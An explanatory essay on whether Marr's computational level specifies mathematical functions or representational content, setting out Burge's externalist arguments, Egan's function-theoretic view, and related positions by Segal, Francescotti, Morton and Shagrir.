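# Does Marr's computational level describe mathematical functions or representational content?

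## Marr's computational level and the two ways of reading it

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The top level, which most writers now call the computational level, specifies what the system computes and why that computation suits its task. The middle level describes the method the system uses, and the bottom level describes the physical machinery that carries it out.

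Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over what a computational-level description contains. Frances Egan holds that it specifies a mathematical function and does not include what the system's states represent. Tyler Burge holds that it identifies those states by the things in the environment that they represent. Oron Shagrir takes a position between the two. After Egan defended her view of mental representation in a 2025 book, Shagrir objected in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that she had yet to deal with cases in which one physical system fits several descriptions of what it computes.

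### A cash register at three levels

Marr (1982) explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The machine does arithmetic, so the first thing to understand is addition. Addition maps a pair of numbers to a single number, for example 3 and 4 to 7. Its abstract properties hold however one writes the numbers or carries out the sum. These facts about addition belong to the "what" of the computational level.

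The "why" needs a separate argument, because a register could just as well multiply the prices. Nobody would want one that did, for reasons that concern shopping rather than the machine. Marr listed four rules that shoppers find fair and matched each to a property of addition.

| Rule for shopping | Property of addition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing costs nothing, and adds nothing to the price of something else | Zero has no effect | 4 + 0 = 4 |
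| The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total | Commutativity | 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 |
| Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each does not affect the total | Associativity | (3 + 4) + 5 = 3 + (4 + 5) |
| Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing | Inverses | 4 + (−4) = 0 |

Multiplication breaks the first rule because a customer who bought only a four-dollar item would owe 4 × 0, or zero dollars. It also breaks the last rule, since 4 × (−4) is −16.

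These rules do not uniquely define addition, although Marr called it a mathematical theorem that they do. A register could cube each price, add the cubes and take the cube root of the result. Zero would not change the bill, the order and grouping of items would not matter, and a refund would bring the bill back to nothing, yet items at three and four dollars would come to about four dollars fifty. Excluding this register requires a further rule, such as that raising a price by one cent raises the bill by one cent. Despite the error, Marr's example still illustrates his distinction between the "why", which consists of requirements set by the machine's surroundings, and the "what", which is an operation that meets them.

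Before the process can run, someone has to choose a way of writing the numbers and a procedure for working on them. These choices make up the middle level, which Marr called representation and algorithm. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two are hard, while the reverse is true in binary. With Arabic numerals, the procedure might be the school method of adding the right-hand digits first and carrying.

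The bottom level is the hardware. A child using a pencil and a cash register using transistors may follow the same carrying procedure on different hardware. Marr also mentions that two colleagues built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and used a standard algorithm to make it play tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes when psychological evidence went against it, but they kept their computational theory of the task unchanged. Marr thought that brain scientists had neglected the computational level. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

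The pairing of "what" with "why" does not depend on having exactly three levels. Marr's earlier paper *Representing Visual Information* uses two, one for what a system computes and why, and the other for how. Its example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematical theory of the transform belongs to the first level, and the ways of obtaining it, whether by a fast computer algorithm or with an optical apparatus, belong to the second.

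Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, find the same pairing in the control of eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals that code the velocity of the eyes and produces signals that code their position. It computes integration, the calculus operation that adds up a changing rate over time. Integration suits the task because the distance between an eye's old and new positions is the integral of its velocity, so a network that computed something else, such as factorisation, would not move the eyes to the right place.

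In vision the task is to recover properties of the world from images, so Marr looked for the counterparts of the shopping rules among general truths about the physical world. In the cash register example, the "what" concerns only numbers, and goods, piles and refunds appear only in the "why". Much of the disagreement between Egan and Burge is about whether a theory of vision divides in the same way, with numbers in one half and surfaces and edges in the other.

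### Functions, vehicles and contents

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that assigns one output to each input, whatever the inputs and outputs stand for. Addition takes 3 and 4 to 7 whether someone is adding up dollars or suitcases. (The sense in which pumping blood is the function of the heart is a different one.)

A vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries a content, and the content is what that state represents. The ink marks 37 and XXXVII are different vehicles with the same content, the number thirty-seven. Content determines when a state is accurate and when it is mistaken. If someone sees a straight stick half under water as bent, their visual state represents a bent stick and is therefore mistaken. A pattern of firing cells, described only as that, is neither accurate nor mistaken. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, accepts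 that attributing content lets a theorist sort the runs of a process into accurate and mistaken ones, but she denies that a state has its content essentially. On her view, the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

Individuating states means deciding which of them count as the same type, and different sciences may decide this differently. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, gives the example of two physically identical answering machines. One, for the singles market, greets callers with "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and greets them with the hotel's name, and the two greetings sound the same. The machines can correctly be classed as one type in physics and their greetings as two types in linguistics, since the greetings differ in grammar and meaning.

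Content is wide if it depends partly on the environment, and narrow if the individual's internal state fixes it. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, explains the distinction in terms of duplicates. A person and a molecule-for-molecule copy of that person can differ in wide content but not in narrow content. The usual example of wide content is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes hold a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical make-up. An Earth dweller and her duplicate on Twin Earth both say that cold water is good to drink on a hot day. Her belief is about H2O and her twin's is about the other liquid, though their internal states are the same.

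Egan illustrates narrow content with an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. A diary entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." A reader who doesn't know which of the two planets the diary comes from can still explain why its author stayed out of the water. Not knowing the planet doesn't seem to weaken the explanation, which on Loar's view relies on content that the diarist shares with her twin.

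Individualism is the view that psychology classifies mental states without essential reference to the environment, so physical duplicates always have the same mental states. Burge rejects individualism. One of his arguments is that Marr's theory of vision, a respected scientific theory, does not conform to it, and this argument made Marr's book important to philosophers of mind.

### The passages that each side cites

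In *Vision*, Marr argues that certain cells in the retina carry the output of a mathematical filter, which smooths the pattern of light intensities and brings out the places where they change sharply. Near the end of the book, in a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, he writes that from a computational point of view the formula for this filter is "a precise specification of what the retina does" (p. 337). The formula contains no term for an edge or a surface. Marr then says that the formula, a slice of retina and a silicon chip built at Hughes Research Laboratories to do the same filtering are similar at the most general level of description of their function. Shagrir and Bechtel quote the remark about the retina in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* when they set out Egan's reading, and it may fit that reading better than any other sentence in the book.

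The context weakens it a little. Marr was contrasting his interests with those of a retinal physiologist, who wants to know how the cells compute the filter, and those of a receptor chemist, who cares about neither question. He was separating levels of explanation and wasn't considering the choice between functions and contents.

Marr had been more guarded on page 68, where he discusses zero-crossings, the points at which the output of the filter passes through zero. They mark abrupt changes of intensity in the image. Marr points out that "edge", the natural word for them, makes us think of a real physical boundary, whereas he had so far described only the zero values of some filters. "We have no right to call these edges", he writes, or if we do, we must say why. He adds that the heart of visual perception is the inference from the structure of an image to the structure of the world outside.

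Both readings can draw on this. If a zero-crossing does not by itself count as an edge, then a theorist can describe the filter completely without mentioning edges, as Egan holds. Yet Marr plainly thought that a theory of vision has to justify using the word "edge", and he immediately looked for the physical assumptions that would justify it.

Something similar happens on page 71, where Marr describes the raw primal sketch, an early stage of visual processing that lists the edges, bars, blobs and line-endings in an image. Egan quotes his remark that the sketch is a very rich description of an image, and takes it as evidence that the elements of the sketch stand for properties of the image and not for things outside it. But in the next sentence Marr says the sketch is important because it is the first representation whose elements are likely to reflect physical reality directly.

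Other passages fit the content reading better. On the first page of his introduction, Marr defines vision as the process of finding out from images what is in the world and where it is. He writes on page 43 that the purpose of visual representations is to provide useful descriptions of aspects of the real world, and on page 75 that the visual system "tries to deal only with physical things". On page 340 he says that a frog, strictly speaking, detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size rather than flies, whereas people compute properties of the real surfaces in front of them. He could hardly have drawn this comparison without an interest in what visual states represent.

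These remarks less clearly belong to the computational level. They might only describe the ability that a theory at that level is meant to explain, which is how Egan takes descriptions of this sort. References to the environment are not decisive either. Francescotti points out that a theory may use a fact to describe a state without making the state's type depend on that fact. Even Marr's summary of the top level can be read either way. He writes that the theory characterises a device's performance as "a mapping from one kind of information to another" (p. 24). The word "mapping" fits the mathematical reading, since a mapping is a function, but "information" fits the representational reading, since information is ordinarily about something.

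### The question

The silicon chip filtered images, as the retina does, so Marr could compare them without separating the formula from what the signals were about. But an identical chip could filter sound. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, discusses a case of this kind, which she takes from Martin Davies. One component of a visual system, the "visex", computes a representation of the surface structure of objects from binocular disparity, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component, the "audex", is part of the auditory system of another creature, actual or imagined, and computes a representation of certain properties of sounds. Swapping the two components would not change how either creature behaves.

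The two components compute the same function, but their states stand for different things, so the question is whether the computational level describes them in the same way. Nobody in the dispute denies that a full account of seeing has to mention surfaces, or that a full account of hearing has to mention sounds. The disagreement is about whether such facts belong in the description at Marr's top level and, if so, in which part of it. The terms can be confusing because Egan uses "computational theory" for all three of Marr's levels together and "theory of the computation" for the top one.

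The literature contains at least six answers.

- The level describes them alike, because it specifies only the function, and talk of surfaces or sounds is what Egan calls an intentional gloss; Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, quote her as holding that a computational theory's commitment to meaning is "merely apparent".
- It describes them differently, because it individuates states by what they represent in the environment; this is the answer that follows from Burge's view, which most philosophers reject, according to *Content Computation and Externalism*.
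- It does ascribe contents, but narrow ones, which physical duplicates share, so the visex and the audex come out alike after all; Egan attributes the narrow reading of Marr to Gabriel Segal.
- It describes them alike in the "what", which is mathematical, and differently in the "why", which concerns the surroundings of each; this follows from the reading that Shagrir and Bechtel defend.
- It names a mathematical function in each case, but content helps to settle which function that is, so one cannot assume that the two components compute the same function before knowing what their states stand for; this is Shagrir's position.
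- Marr's theory leaves the matter open, because it is neutral between wide and narrow ways of individuating content, as Francescotti argues.

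## Burge's argument that the level specifies content

Tyler Burge set out his reading of Marr in "Individualism and Psychology", published in *The Philosophical Review* in January 1986. According to the list of publications in UCLA's *Tyler Burge*, the part on vision came out again in 1987 as "Marr's Theory of Vision", with some new introductory material. Burge had two arguments against individualism. Only the second concerns Marr, but a weakness in the first shows why a scientific theory was so useful to him.

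Burge's first argument is about beliefs. In Egan's retelling, a man called Burt thinks he has arthritis in his thigh because he doesn't know that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burt's physical duplicate lives in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for a disease that also affects the long bones of the leg. So Burt has a false belief about arthritis, while his duplicate has a true belief about a different disease. Psychologists ascribe beliefs with clauses such as "that he has arthritis in his thigh", which fits only Burt. Burge therefore concluded that psychology individuates beliefs partly by facts about a person's community.

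Brian Loar's reply uses the example of Paul, an English speaker who believes he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris, Paul hears of a disease called "arthrite" and decides he has that as well. The French word means arthritis, so the same clause reports both beliefs. But only the belief he holds in English combines with his English belief that people with arthritis should take aspirin. If one clause can report two beliefs that play different roles in his reasoning, such clauses are a poor guide to how psychology sorts beliefs. Marr's theory gave Burge evidence that does not depend on how people report beliefs.

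### The argument from Marr's theory

Egan lays out Burge's second argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Marr's theory is intentional, meaning that it ascribes representational content to visual states.
2. It individuates its basic representations by the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
3. So if those physical conditions had been regularly different, the person's visual states would have had different contents.
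4. One can conceive of different conditions, and perhaps different laws of optics, that regularly cause the same events in the person's eyes and nervous system.
5. In such a case the contents would differ even though the person's bodily history, described without mentioning content, stayed the same, at least up to a certain time.
6. The theory individuates some perceptual states by their content.
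7. Therefore individualism is false for the theory of vision.

Shagrir remarks in *Content Computation and Externalism* that the conclusion already follows if content individuates the states and the environment individuates the content. The imagined environment illustrates the point. These two claims are separate, because a philosopher can accept that visual content is wide and still deny that Marr's theory uses it to sort states. Egan does this, and argues that the theory is not intentional at all because the intentional wording belongs to Marr's exposition.

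Burge needs only the word "some" in the sixth step to refute individualism, because he defines individualism as covering all the mental states of a person or animal, and one class of exceptions is enough to refute it. A claim about "some" states does not settle what Marr's top level contains. Burge could be right about individualism even if large parts of the computational level contained no representational content.

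Burge thought Marr's theory was evidently intentional because Marr formulated its top levels in intentional terms. He wrote that the method at these levels is to show "how the problem of arriving at certain veridical representations is solved". He argued more extensively that normal causes individuate the representations, supporting this claim with Marr's own examples.

One example concerns zero-crossings. Filters of different sizes each produce their own set of zero-crossings. Marr had to explain why zero-crossings that coincide across filter sizes should correspond to a single thing in the world, such as an edge or a shadow. He answered that the things that cause intensity changes have definite locations and are not scattered about or made up of waves. If this were false, the coincidence would not be evidence of an edge.

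Another example is the representation of solid shape. People often see a flat silhouette as a solid object. Marr proposed that the visual system represents such objects with generalized cones, surfaces made by moving a cross-section along an axis, as a potter's vase might be. He did not get this idea from neurons. As Francescotti recounts, he began with three physical assumptions:

- each line of sight that grazes the object touches its surface at exactly one point;
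- points that are close together in the image are close together on the object;
- the points on the surface that project to the outline all lie in one plane.

Marr then stated a theorem that if a smooth surface meets these conditions from all distant viewpoints in any one plane, it is a generalized cone. From this he inferred that human vision probably represents generalized cones.

In both examples Marr starts from the fact that people mostly see correctly, and chooses contents that help explain their success. Burge called the theory "success-oriented" for this reason. He argued that if a species dealt successfully with different visible properties, a theorist would ascribe different types of representation to it, "regardless of whether the individual organism's physical mechanisms were different".

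### Shadows and cracks

Burge also gave a simpler example in 1986, in which a woman's visual system enters a state, V, when a small thin shadow falls on a surface in front of her. Such shadows are common where she lives, while cracks of the same size are rare. When she does come across a crack in the right light, it also puts her into V, and she mistakenly sees it as a shadow.

Her physical duplicate lives in a world where thin cracks are common and, perhaps because the laws of optics are different, shadows never put anybody into V. A crack causes the same retinal pattern and nerve firing in the duplicate as a shadow does in the first woman. If V represented a shadow in both women, the duplicate would be wrong every time, although she and everyone around her get on perfectly well. Burge concludes that her state represents a crack. The two women then differ in what they see, though nothing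 inside them accounts for the difference.

If V represented whatever happened to cause it, V could never be wrong, and the first woman would not be mistaken on the occasions when cracks cause it. Burge ties content to what normally causes a state so that a state with an abnormal cause can count as an error.

The case is hard to describe in detail because touch can distinguish a crack from a shadow, so the two women's bodily histories would diverge as soon as one of them reached out. Burge can answer this with his qualification "at least up to a certain time", and he is also free to change the laws of physics. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, finds none of Burge's examples convincing, though he sees nothing impossible in what they are meant to illustrate. The argument requires only that such a case be possible. But vision scientists have little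 reason to decide what they would say about creatures living under different laws of optics, so their practice may not settle the matter as firmly as Burge supposed.

Jerry Fodor thought that no science could classify states in this way. He argued that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that a difference in a person's surroundings doesn't change the causal powers of her mental states unless it affects her body. He compared Burge's proposal to an absurd physics in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" when a certain dime of Fodor's is heads up and a "T-particle" when it is tails up. Fodor could then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the coin.

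Burge had already answered this charge by distinguishing causation from classification. "Causation is local", he wrote, meaning that the environment affects a person only by stimulating her body. Classification need not be local, because classing something by its surroundings does not imply that the surroundings act on it from afar. Egan agrees with Burge on this point. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by origin, and if an animal exactly like a pterodactyl evolved today from other ancestors, biologists would call it a new species. She thinks the trouble with H-particles is that they explain nothing beyond what ordinary physics already explains. Burge therefore has to show that the difference between seeing a shadow and seeing a crack helps explain vision.

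### Could the content cover both?

Gabriel Segal agreed with Burge that Marr's theory ascribes contents, but in "Seeing What is Not There" (1989) he argued that the contents are narrow. His view implies that V has the same content in both women, and that this content covers both shadows and cracks. The first woman's vision is therefore correct when a crack puts her into V. If she then thinks she is looking at a shadow, the mistake is in her thinking.

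Egan objects that content of this kind would have to include every possible normal cause of the state, making it a very long disjunction of a shadow, or a crack, or whatever else might regularly produce V in some world. She also argues from Segal's own principle that what a stage of processing represents depends closely on what the next stage exploits. It's hard to see how the next stage could exploit a long list of possible causes. It could use a feature of the image just as well, and a theorist can describe that feature without narrow content.

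A defender of Segal could answer that a general content can cover several causes without listing them. "Thin dark mark on a surface" applies to shadows and cracks without mentioning either, much as "furniture" applies to chairs and tables. This answer works for the two women, but not for a third duplicate in a world where V is usually caused by a thread hanging in the air. The content would then have to become more general again. After enough such changes, it would describe little more than the pattern in the image, and Segal's position would be close to Egan's.

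Narrow content also has trouble with illusions. In a stereogram, two flat pictures, one for each eye, give the viewer an impression of depth. Scientists count this as an illusion because the pictures are flat. But in another possible world, such pairs of pictures could be the normal cause of the same visual state. If the state's content covers both flat pictures and real depth, the viewer in our world makes no mistake. If the content is depth in both worlds, the inhabitants of that other world are wrong nearly all the time, however successfully they act. Burge's account avoids both results by letting the content differ between the worlds, though someone who cares less about explaining success could accept that a whole population misperceives.

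### Does using the environment make content depend on it?

Francescotti distinguishes describing a state by a fact from individuating it by that fact. For example, a doctor learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, but having a fever doesn't depend on there being a thermometer. This distinction counts against Burge's claim that normal causes individuate the representations.

He makes the point with a story about psychologists who study unfamiliar organisms and are convinced from the start that the brain alone fixes what a visual state represents. They still have to find out which features the organisms can detect, for example whether the organisms can tell an edge from a shadow. If the organisms turn out to be bad at seeing depth, the team won't credit them with representations of generalized cones. If the organisms notice changes of light better than people do, the team may suppose that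 they have more filters. Facts about the environment guide the research and appear in the finished theory, but the psychologists can still hold that the brain alone fixes what a visual state represents.

The story is coherent, but it includes only one kind of organism, and Burge's argument depends on comparing two. The team might then discover a second species, physically identical to the first, that lives successfully where cracks play the role that shadows play for the first. The method that led them to write "shadow" would now lead them to write "crack". They would have to change the method, find a content that suits both species, or stop believing that the brain alone fixes content.

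Francescotti does consider a similar point, as an objection about information. According to the objection, a creature that is usually wrong about horizontal edges is not processing information about them. So if a person's duplicate lived where nearly all of that person's visual states would be false, the duplicate's states would have to have different contents. Francescotti replies that Marr assumes only that the typical human visual system is mostly right, so one human in surroundings that don't suit his eyes could be mostly wrong. This is a good answer for a stranded individual, but Burge was writing about a species that is well adapted to its surroundings, whose members typically succeed too.

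Francescotti's distinction is a more serious problem for some of Burge's allies. Patricia Kitcher argued in 1988 that a theorist who follows Marr must use information about the environment to describe both the representations and the constraints that resolve ambiguities in the image. She concluded that Marr's project "makes essential reference to factors beyond the subject's skin". But Francescotti disputes whether the reference is essential to individuating the states or only to finding out about them. Martin Davies supported Burge with a different argument, about the visex and the audex. He argued that a theory of the visex generalises over visexes as parts of visual systems, and concluded that their states belong to different computational types from those of the audex. Shagrir objects that Burge and Davies both consider only cases in which the formal structure stays the same.

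### Different theories for different environments

Morton accepts Burge's conclusion in a restricted form, which he states with a definition from the theory of computation. Let P be the physical process that takes each state c of a mechanism to the state that follows it. Let I be an interpretation function, which Morton applies directly to physical states and which assigns each of them a value. The mechanism computes the function F if, for every state c,

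I(P(c)) = F(I(c)).

Running the mechanism and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting the starting state and then applying F.

The definition allows one process to compute different functions under different interpretations. Suppose a state s stands for a disparity of 2 units between the two eyes' images, and the process always leads from s to a state t. In our world, say, that disparity goes with a depth difference of 50 millimetres, so t stands for that difference and F(2) = 50. In another world with different optics, the same disparity is unrelated to depth and goes with a surface curvature of 7, so t stands for that curvature and F′(2) = 7. The equation holds in both cases, and the step from s to t is physically the same.

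Morton understands Burge to claim that a scientist in the second world should prefer the theory that mentions curvature. Morton agrees, provided that the relation between disparity and curvature holds there and that the rest of the visual system can be interpreted to match. A physical system computes every function under some interpretation, so theorists need a reason to choose a particular interpretation, and wanting to explain why the creature sees successfully is a good reason.

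Morton adds the restriction that, within a single theory, the same neural state must always receive the same interpretation. Otherwise a theorist could let V stand for a shadow whenever a shadow was there and for a crack whenever a crack was there. Vision would then never go wrong, and its success would need no explanation. Morton takes this rule from Fodor's "methodological solipsism", the principle that mental processes depend only on the formal properties of representations, not on what they represent or whether they are true. Fodor, who defended the principle, and Kitcher, who rejected it, both took it to exclude facts about the environment from psychology altogether. Morton thinks they read too much into it.

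Burge can accept the restriction without weakening his argument much, since his examples compare creatures in different environments. The shadow case even depends on the restriction. When the first woman meets a crack, she makes a mistake only because V keeps its content from one occasion to the next.

Morton disagrees with Burge about the role of content in the theory. He holds that content helps to justify choosing a particular computational theory for a mechanism in its environment, but does not help to explain how one state of the mechanism leads to the next, which depends only on non-semantic properties. He still keeps content at Marr's top level. Against Egan, he argues that the main purpose of this level is to show that computing a certain function is enough to extract the information vision needs at that stage, and that no one can show this without saying what the states stand for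 in the normal environment.

### Burge's later account of perception

In 1986 Burge treated the intentional character of Marr's theory as obvious, and in 2005 he dismissed as "misinformed" the view that the theory assigns no contents. These remarks came without an argument, but he offers one in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he asks what perceptual representation is and how it differs from simpler kinds of sensitivity to the world.

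Many things carry information without representing anything, in Burge's sense. The rings of a tree vary with its age, for example, but they can't misrepresent it. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them towards water with little oxygen, which suits them. Burge thinks a biologist can explain this by describing the causes of the alignment and its benefits to the bacterium. In his view, it adds nothing to say that the particles represent the direction of such water, or that they misrepresent it when a magnet is nearby. He calls states of this kind sensory registration.

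On Burge's account, perception begins with the constancies, which are capacities to represent a property as the same while the stimulation it causes varies a great deal. White paper in deep shade can send less light to the eye than black paper in sunshine, but it still looks white. To achieve this, the visual system has to separate the effect of the surface from that of the lighting. The light that reaches the eye doesn't determine how to do so, because many combinations of surface and lighting would produce the same stimulation. Vision scientists try to explain how the system settles on one combination, and why it is usually the right one. The conditions under which a state is accurate are therefore part of what they are explaining, whereas an explanation of the bacterium can leave such conditions out.

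Burge concludes that perception is a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than adopt for convenience. He holds that it doesn't require language or thought and that many animals have it, including some insects. A perception also doesn't have to resemble a belief. In a later paper on levels of representation, Burge connects propositional structure with the ability to make propositional inferences, which he distinguishes from the transformations within the visual system. Egan and Morton had both doubted that the states of early vision are intentional in the rich sense that applies to beliefs. Burge's account doesn't require them to be, which removes one reason to resist his reading of Marr.

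The difference between registering and perceiving matters in a recent dispute about shape perception. A round dinner plate held at a slant projects an ellipse onto the retina. In 2020 Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone concluded from experiments that perceptual mechanisms represent this elliptical "perspectival shape" as well as the plate's actual shape. Tyler Burge and his son Johannes, a vision scientist, disputed this conclusion in a 2022 paper. If Burge's distinction is sound, the visual system can register the ellipse and use it to work out the plate's shape and slant, while the person sees only a round plate at a slant. So an experiment in which the ellipse affects people's responses would not by itself show that they perceive an ellipse.

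Burge's later account retains his central claim from 1986 but states it carefully. National Tsing Hua University's *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes his 2010 book as saying that the natures of "many" mental states depend constitutively on relations between the individual and a subject matter beyond the individual. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez published in 2014, Burge presents his view as a framework that perceptual psychologists had assumed without articulating it. This is more ambitious than his earlier appeal to the wording of one theory, and it makes Marr's choice of words less important to the argument.

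By Burge's standard, some of what Marr described is also not perception. The retina's filter produces a different output when the lighting changes from place to place, and it cannot distinguish a shadow from a mark on a surface. By the test of constancy, it registers light but does not perceive anything. Marr's remark that a formula describes precisely what the retina does fits Egan's reading well, but the remark is consistent with Burge's later view too, because that view does not treat the retina as perceiving. Burge's case depends on the later stages, where Marr's theory deals with the depth, orientation and shape of surfaces.

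Burge's account still faces two difficulties. One, raised in a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is that Burge relies too heavily on vision and overlooks what is distinctive about the other senses. The other is the disjunction problem, a new form of Segal's suggestion: why say that a state represents shadows rather than shadows-or-cracks? Burge answers by appealing to the properties that matter in an animal's ordinary activities, such as finding food or moving about. This helps when the alternatives make a difference to what the animal needs to do, but it helps less with shadows and cracks, at least while the animal is only looking at them.

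The constancies are Burge's best evidence in the dispute about Marr's top level, but Egan could resist them. Suppose a formula turns the pattern of light on the retina into an array of numbers, and gives the white paper 0.8 in both sunshine and shade. The formula does not explain why 0.8 is correct both times. It is correct because the paper reflects four fifths of the light that falls on it, and Burge would say that a theory that leaves this out has left out the constancy. Egan can agree that the paper's reflectance belongs in a description of the ability that scientists want to explain, and still hold that the theory which explains the ability consists of the formula and an account of how the brain computes it.

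## Egan's argument that the level specifies a mathematical function

Egan rejects the first step of Burge's seven-step argument, the claim that Marr's theory is intentional. Her own argument begins with the more basic question of how computational theorists decide when two physical states count as the same.

### How physical states become computational states

Suppose an engineer wants to describe an electronic circuit as adding numbers. The circuit's voltages vary continuously and are seldom exactly equal. The engineer ignores most of this variation and counts, say, every voltage below one volt as one symbol and every voltage above four volts as another. Egan calls a rule that groups physical states this way a realization function. An interpretation function then assigns a number to each symbol, whereas Morton applied the interpretation function directly to physical states.

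Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, draws the two rules as two layers. In her example, two physical states together cause a third. The realization function maps the three states to three symbols, and the interpretation function maps those symbols to 2, 3 and 5. The circuit computes addition if the states assigned n and m together always cause the state assigned n + m.

In her 1992 paper, Egan uses only the lower layer to reach a conclusion about duplicates. The argument runs roughly as follows.

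1. A computational theory types states by a realization function.
2. A realization function groups states by their physical features and makes no reference to what they stand for.
3. Physical duplicates have the same internal physical features, so any realization function that fits one fits the other.
4. Duplicates are therefore in the same computational states, whatever their surroundings.
5. Duplicates in different surroundings can differ in cognitive content.
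6. Cognitive content is therefore no part of what makes a computational state the type of state it is.

Egan supports the first two steps by pointing out that computational theorists aim to show how a physical mechanism could perform the task. A circuit responds to voltages, not to their meanings. If a theorist could describe some stage of the process only by saying what its states represent, nobody would know how to program a machine to carry out that stage.

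Marr described what some stages deliver without fully explaining how they deliver it. Egan treats content in such cases as a temporary label, much as a doctor may speak of "whatever is causing this rash" before anyone has identified the virus. The label is useful only if it picks something out, so she thinks the theorist is committed to a full description of the process that does not mention content.

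The third step needs qualifying because many groupings may fit the same circuit, and Egan claims only that duplicates share all of them. Her conclusion also requires that the surroundings never help determine which grouping is right, whereas Shagrir holds that they sometimes do.

Egan can make this argument and still accept wide content. Robert Cummins, whose account of computation is close to hers, concluded in 1989 that if duplicates share their computational states, they must also share a narrow content. Egan replies that this follows only if the states have their contents essentially, which she denies.

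Even if all six steps are sound, they do not establish what Marr's top level contains. A theorist of vision could individuate states without regard to content and then describe what they represent, as Francescotti's distinction between describing and individuating implies. Egan therefore needs a further argument that content is not part of the theory.

In 1991, Egan imagined someone whose vision fits Marr's theory moving to an environment where, on Burge's account, her visual states would have different contents. If those contents were part of the theory, a different theory would have to be true of her, even though her visual system had not changed. Egan finds this implausible because Marr wanted to describe the mechanisms of vision, and these would go on computing the same functions.

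Burge could reply that a single traveller keeps the contents she had at home, so the example would have to be about a population that had always lived in the other environment. It is less clear that Marr meant his theory to cover such people.

### The edge filter

Marr's filter shows what a purely mathematical description looks like. It combines a blur with an operation called the Laplacian. The blur replaces the light intensity at each point of the image with a weighted average of the intensities around it that favors nearer points. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose width σ determines how much fine detail the blur removes. The Laplacian measures how the intensity's rate of change is itself changing. On a steady gradient the rate of change is constant, so the Laplacian is zero. Where the intensity jumps, the rate of change rises and then falls, so the Laplacian is positive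 on one side of the jump and negative on the other.

A single set of weights does both jobs. For a point at distance r from the centre of the filter, the weight is

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²).

The weight is negative at the centre, reaches zero at r = σ√2, then becomes positive and approaches zero again. Each output is thus a comparison between a small patch of the image and the ring around it.

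A simpler version leaves out the blur and works along a single row of points. The output at each point is the sum of its two neighbours' intensities minus twice its own, so the weights are 1, −2, 1. Suppose a row of six points crosses from a dark region into a bright one.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | none | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | none |

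At the third point the sum is 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, and at the fourth it is 10 − 100 + 50 = −40. The end points have no output because each has only one neighbour. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where the intensity jumps. If a brighter lamp doubled all the intensities, the outputs would double too, but the sign would still change in the same place.

Now suppose the six numbers are sound levels in six neighbouring bands of pitch, measured at the same moment. The outputs are still 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change of sign now marks the pitch above which the sound is louder, and a creature might use it to recognise a call.

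The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but they differ in what the inputs measure, what the change of sign is evidence of, and what would count as a mistake. If a shadow causes the jump in light, a theorist may say that the visual system has mistaken the shadow for the edge of an object, which would make no sense as a complaint about the sound levels. An output of 35 at the third point, however, would be wrong in both cases, because 10 − 20 + 50 is 40. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, accordingly distinguishes failing to compute a function from failing at a task such as seeing. In poor light, for example, a device can fail to see even though it computes its function perfectly.

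Egan calls a description of this kind function-theoretic. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) argues that it explains something a list of inputs and outputs would not. Once a theorist recognises that a device computes a familiar function, the device's seemingly jumbled responses make sense, and the theorist can predict its outputs for untried inputs. Mathematicians have usually already worked out several algorithms for the function, so the theorist also has hypotheses about how the brain might compute it.

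Egan gives an example from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching. In one step of the process, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to find the movement required. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the target at (40, 25), the difference is (30, 5). A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can find his course with the same subtraction. The mathematical description covers both cases, unlike a description in terms of hands and targets, which fits only the brain.

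### The visex and the audex

The edge filter, interpreted in two ways, resembles Davies's visex and audex, the physically identical components of a visual and an auditory system. Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) calls the filter a real-life case of this kind and considers it likely that each sense has such a device. By 2014 she thought this only "not implausible". She offers no physiological evidence for this claim, but her argument needs only that such a case be possible.

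Davies used the case to argue against individualism, and Egan uses it to argue in favour. They agree on the facts of the case and disagree only about what a computational theory is properly about. Davies takes a theory of the visex to be about part of a visual system, so on his view it does not apply to the audex. Egan takes the theory to be about the component by itself, and for her the creature around it "is just so much environment".

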